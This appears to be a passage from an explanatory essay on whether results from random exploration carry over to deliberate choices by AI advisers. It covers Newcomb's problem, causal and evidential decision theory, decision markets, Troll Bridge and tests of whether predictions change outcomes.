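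If a log of exploration rounds was complete before training began, developers can also use it to test the new Predictor and choose between versions, because the Predictor's forecasts can't have influenced the logged outcomes. But a Predictor that is wrong about a new product stays wrong until the next training run, and if developers discard it because of its live errors, they reintroduce the feedback they meant to exclude.

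The guardrail also affects what future datasets contain. With α = 0.5, it would block the patch because of the 1% world, and the machines would stay unpatched. Like the forecast for the unlucky supplier, the 1% estimate could then stay unchanged indefinitely, unless someone tried the patch on a machine whose data the company could do without.

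## Do results from random actions carry over to deliberate ones?

Exploration shows what happens when a random draw picks an action, but the chooser wants to know what will happen when she picks it on purpose. The calculations so far rely on the assumption that P(Y | do(a)) doesn't depend on why the chooser takes a. This is safe for advertisements, because a viewer can't tell whether a draw or a forecast selected the picture. It is less safe when other people interpret or anticipate the action, even if the draw is fair and the log is complete.

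### Reactions to the reason for a choice

Suppose a board dismisses its chief executive. If everyone knows a coin flip decided it, the staff learn nothing about the company from the dismissal, but if the board acted deliberately, the staff may suspect hidden losses and some may leave. Those departures are a real effect of the deliberate dismissal, not a result of confounding, but openly random dismissals would never reveal them.

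*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an agent that sometimes explores at random and is applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character, or can read the agent's source code. If the agent steals only in rare random trials, the interviewer may not foresee the theft or may excuse it as a one-off. The trials would then make stealing look profitable, although an agent that stole habitually would never get the job.

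With a good log, the company can partly check this by comparing random and deliberate rounds in which the chooser took the same action in the same situation with the same information. If the outcomes differ by more than chance would explain, either people are responding to the reason for the choice or the chooser used information missing from the log.

### One label for several actions

Hudson's diner, who asked about restaurants but not dishes, shows another way the results can differ. Suppose she enjoys a noodle shop's speciality 90% of the time and its cheapest dish 40% of the time. When a coin flip sends her there, she doesn't bother to study the menu and orders the speciality only a quarter of the time. When she has picked the place herself, she orders it three quarters of the time. Her chances of enjoying the meal are

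random: 0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 40% = 52.5%
deliberate: 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 40% = 77.5%.

Similarly, a manager who launches a kettle because of a lottery may give it a small budget and a junior team. The remedy is to include the dish, or the budget and team, in the definition of each action before the draw. The speciality then has a 90% chance of pleasing the diner, whether she orders it by choice or because of the draw. But this creates more actions to try, so exploration takes longer.

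### When a trial becomes routine

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical self-driving car that chooses at random each day whether to drive carefully or aggressively. Other drivers don't know which it has chosen, so they treat it the same way every day. This random trial would presumably favour careful driving, because having fewer accidents would outweigh the longer journeys.

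If the company then makes all its cars careful, other drivers will learn that these cars rarely take risks and may cut in front of them. People have reportedly bullied timid self-driving cars. Journeys become longer than in the trial, and some of the safety benefit disappears.

Comparing random and deliberate rounds wouldn't reveal this problem, because other drivers respond to the car's reputation, not to the behaviour drawn for that day. The company would have to randomise the whole policy, for example by running careful cars in some cities and aggressive ones in others for long enough that drivers notice. But an experiment in 20 cities has only 20 independent units, however many journeys the cars make.

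### Forecasts that change outcomes

A forecast can also affect how well an action turns out, not just whether it is chosen. For example, engineers may test a software fix less carefully because the adviser is confident in it. Choosing at random doesn't remove this effect and may even hide it, because actions taken only at random tend to be those with poor forecasts. Suppose the adviser gives a fix a 40% chance of working. The company installs it only at random, and it works 80% of the time because worried engineers test it thoroughly. The adviser learns this and raises its forecast to 80%. The company now installs the fix deliberately, the engineers relax, and it works only 65% of the time.

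Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose a test for whether predictions influence outcomes. Comparing cases that received different predictions isn't enough, since a predictor gives different predictions to different kinds of case. They therefore assign yes-or-no predictions at random and compare the outcomes. If a share α₀ of outcomes are positive after one prediction and α₁ after the other, they estimate that each group needs about

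N = 3.84 × [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²]

cases for a test at the usual 5% significance level. To detect a difference between 50% and 60%, that is about 190 cases per group. For a difference between 50% and 51%, it is about 19,200. Even these numbers are optimistic, because with N cases the test would miss a real effect about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it takes roughly twice as many.

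Gower-Winter and Krempl tested the method mainly on simulated effects, since they knew of no dataset made to study the question. For a real example they used records from the fashion site ZOZOTOWN, which had placed some recommended items at random on the left, centre or right of the page. They treated position as the prediction and clicks as the outcome. Position seemed to matter in the men's section (p = 0.014) but not in the women's (p = 0.87). The effect was so small that the test detected it in only 52% of samples of 100,000. The example shows that the statistical method works on real data, but it doesn't show that a forecast changed an outcome.

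The test compares overall averages, so it can miss an effect that helps some cases and harms others. It also detects any influence of the prediction, including influence through the action. To isolate influence that doesn't pass through the action, a company would have to hold the action fixed and vary only the forecast people see. Showing people random forecasts would be hard to justify in a hospital, because most of them are false. A milder version would show the real forecast to a randomly chosen half of the teams installing a fix and withhold it from the rest.

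Heitzig proposes that the adviser report a range of probabilities that is meant to remain correct after people read it. He objects to asking what would happen if nobody read the answer, because the person asking is about to read it. If the start-up in his example would have a 30% chance of success with no forecast, then under his simplifying assumptions the adviser should report a range from 10% to 30%. The 10% is where the forecast would settle if people kept asking for an updated one.

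### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem is an extreme case of an environment that responds to the kind of chooser it faces. It is named after the physicist William Newcomb, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) gives the standard version. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1 million or nothing. You may take only the opaque box or both boxes. A highly accurate predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty.

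Suppose a chooser faces this problem many times and occasionally lets a coin flip decide. The predictor identifies the chooser's usual choice correctly 99% of the time but can't foresee when the coin will decide or how it will land.

| Average winnings | Chooser who usually takes one box | Chooser who usually takes both |
|---|---|---|
| Coin picks one box | $990,000 | $10,000 |
| Coin picks both boxes | $991,000 | $11,000 |
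| Deliberate choice | $990,000 | $11,000 |

The random rounds show that taking both boxes adds $1,000 for either chooser, but in the deliberate rounds, people who usually take one box win $979,000 more than people who usually take both.

### Which average should guide the choice?

Causal decision theory uses interventional probabilities to recommend the action with the best expected effects, holding fixed everything the action can't influence. Evidential decision theory uses observational probabilities, so it treats the choice itself as evidence about the world and recommends the action with the best expected outcome given that evidence. In Newcomb's problem, causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, while evidential decision theory recommends taking only one.

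The causal side argues that the money is already in the box or it isn't, and that taking both boxes gives $1,000 more in either case. A student could argue in the same way that she is better off not studying, whether she is going to pass or fail, but this ignores that studying affects whether she passes. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a textbook chapter, explains that the two theories disagree about whether the argument needs the contents of the box to be causally or probabilistically independent of the choice. The contents are causally independent of it, but not probabilistically independent.

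Medical examples are usually thought to favour the causal side. In one that *Egan and Agents* discusses, a state that precedes migraines makes people eat chocolate, but the chocolate doesn't cause the migraines, so giving it up wouldn't prevent them. The philosopher David Lewis complained that evidential decision theory recommends an irrational policy of "managing the news". Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree with Lewis about the theory but think Newcomb's problem doesn't prove him right, because other theories also recommend taking one box.

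In their best-known argument, defenders of the evidential side ask people who take both boxes, "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, replies that doing well because of your opportunities is different from doing well because of your decisions. On this view, people who take one box are rich because the predictor gave them a full box, not because they chose well. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, accepts that evidential choosers tend to end up far richer in this problem, but argues that their success doesn't generalise.

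Learning from experience can support the evidential side too. Oesterheld (2018) shows in *Doing what has worked well in the past* that someone who repeats the choices that were followed by high rewards in similar problems will act as evidential decision theory recommends. In the table, that person would notice that taking one box usually preceded a large payment.

None of this justifies using a confounded forecast in an ordinary decision. *futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* describes decision markets as implementing a form of evidential decision theory. But a doctor who follows that theory would also use what she knows about a patient's severity, and once she has done so, sending the patient home gives her no more evidence about how ill he is. Evidential and causal decision theory therefore usually agree in everyday cases. The forecasts in the invented hospital went wrong because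 the adviser lacked information that the doctors had.

The theories can also agree about Newcomb's problem if the chooser can commit to a policy before the predictor acts. The policy then causes the predictor to fill the box, so causal decision theory favours committing to take one box. A company planning how its cars will drive is in this position, so it should compare policies instead of single days.

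### Does random settlement produce causal decisions?

Some proponents of decision markets argue that settling bets only on rounds where the action is chosen at random always leads to the choices that causal decision theory recommends. They reason that the factors behind a deliberate choice can't affect a random draw. A participant in an online discussion applied the idea to Newcomb's problem and came to doubt that it always works.

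Suppose the predictor is always right about deliberate choices but can't foresee the draw. One market estimates the chance that the opaque box is full if the draw picks one box, and another estimates the same chance if it picks both. Call the prices p₁ and p₂. In deliberate rounds, the chooser takes both boxes whenever

$1,000,000 × p₂ + $1,000 > $1,000,000 × p₁.

If the prices lead the chooser to take both boxes, the predictor leaves the opaque box empty in every round, including the random ones. Both prices fall to zero, and the chooser keeps taking both. If the prices lead the chooser to take one box, the predictor always fills it and both prices rise to 1. The chooser then goes back to taking both for the extra $1,000. The only stable result is that both prices are zero and the chooser wins $1,000 each time. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, and both prices are correct. But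 neither price shows that a chooser with a different habit would win $1 million.

If the predictor can foresee the draw, the opaque box is full exactly when the draw picks one box. The prices become 1 and 0, and the chooser takes one box. The draw is then not random in the relevant sense, because whatever determines it also influences the box's contents through the predictor. A program that draws its actions from a seed could face the same problem if the seed is known, so it should keep the seed secret until the outcome has been observed.

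### What a learning program settles on

Bell and colleagues study programs that learn the average reward of each action and increasingly take the action with the highest estimate. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds 5. The opaque box holds 10 with a probability equal to π, the program's own probability of taking only that box. Taking both boxes always adds 5, but the program's average reward is

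π × 10π + (1 − π) × (10π + 5) = 5 + 5π.

The program does best by always taking one box, which gives it 10, and worst by always taking both, which gives it 5. Bell and colleagues prove that a program that keeps exploring and whose estimates become accurate can settle only on a "ratifiable" policy. Under such a policy, every action the program takes is the best one, given that others expect that policy. Here, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes. A program that stopped exploring early might stay with one box, since it would never discover the extra 5 from taking both. Exploration therefore makes the program's forecasts more accurate but lowers its reward.

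Other programs never settle on a policy. In a problem called Death in Damascus, you must choose between two cities, and Death has gone to the one where he predicts you will be. The best policy is to choose each city half the time. A program that takes its top-ranked action except when it explores can't do this once exploration becomes rare, so it keeps switching between the cities. A security patrol that thieves can predict has a similar problem.

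Bell and colleagues mention a possible remedy, which is to learn the value of whole policies instead of single actions. They are unsure how practical this would be.

### Exploration as a definition of "what if"

Researchers who study the foundations of AI agents have a more basic reason to care about exploration. An agent that can predict its own behaviour may have trouble predicting what would happen if it did something else. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. If the agent is certain that it will take the $5, then the probability of any outcome given that it takes the $10 is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The agent could therefore believe that nothing good would come of taking the $10, take the $5 for that reason, and never find out that it was wrong, which is also how the unlucky supplier kept being passed over.

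An agent that sometimes explores by acting at random can define "what would happen if I took the $10" as "what has happened when I took it at random in similar situations". This works only if the agent can't tell in advance when it will explore. Otherwise it could treat exploration as a separate kind of situation and learn nothing from it about ordinary choices.

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* points out that an agent that explores at random has two ways of taking the same action, by choosing it and by exploring. In one example, the agent can take $5 or $10, and it gets a much larger reward if a predictor expects it to take the $5. The predictor can't tell when the agent will explore, so exploring never changes the prediction. The agent therefore learns to take the $10 and misses the larger reward.

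The Troll Bridge problem is designed so that random trials give the wrong answer. In the simple version in *musings on exploration*, an agent gets 0.5 for staying on its side of a river and 1 for crossing a bridge. But if the agent crosses as an experiment, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. An agent that learns only from its experiments will never choose to cross, although crossing deliberately is safe. This is the reverse of the trick coin, where the deliberate rounds were misleading and the random ones gave the right answer.

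*Troll Bridge* notes that an ordinary learning program can still succeed if it starts out expecting the crossing to go well, because it then crosses deliberately and sees that the bridge holds. The full problem is harder and concerns agents that reason by formal proof. The troll destroys the bridge if the agent crosses while exploring or because its logic is inconsistent. The agent reasons as follows:

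1. Suppose I can prove that crossing leads to an explosion.
2. I would then cross only while exploring or because my logic is inconsistent.
3. In either case, the troll would blow up the bridge.
4. So if I can prove that crossing leads to an explosion, it does lead to one.

Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that anyone who can prove a statement of the form "if I can prove P, then P is true" can also prove P. The agent therefore proves that crossing leads to an explosion and refuses to cross. Some agents would cross safely for a long time, then discover the proof and stop.

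*musings on exploration* argues that the puzzle is unfair because it punishes the experiments agents need to learn about causes. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* mentions that an agent can easily pass the test if it is given a separate notion of what its actions would bring about, as in causal decision theory. An adviser would still have to get that notion from somewhere other than its own experiments.

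### How common are these cases?

Nobody seems to have counted how often results from random actions fail to carry over to deliberate ones. In the discussion of *Troll Bridge*, a defender of the example doesn't claim that such cases are common. Bell and colleagues believe that environments often respond to a program's policy when it deals with people or other programs, but that most real situations depend only partly on the policy. Most of what happens to a self-driving car, for example, depends on what it does at the time rather than on its reputation.

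AI advisers are most likely to meet milder forms of Newcomb's problem when they advise on repeated decisions about people or companies with something at stake. A new supplier may deliver on time during a trial to win the contract, then become careless once it has won. Similarly, a tax office might audit nearly every large company and skip a random 2%. The skipped companies filed honest returns because they expected an audit, so audits would appear to achieve nothing. If the office stopped auditing, companies would soon notice and declare less. Here too, the companies respond before the tax office acts, based on what they expect it to do.

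These companies can observe what the tax office usually does, so they need no special skill at prediction. The office could learn more by openly cutting audits in a few randomly chosen regions for several years. The company with the new supplier can keep comparing deliveries after the switch with those in the trial. It can also keep sending some randomly chosen orders to the old supplier, so that it has current figures for that supplier too.
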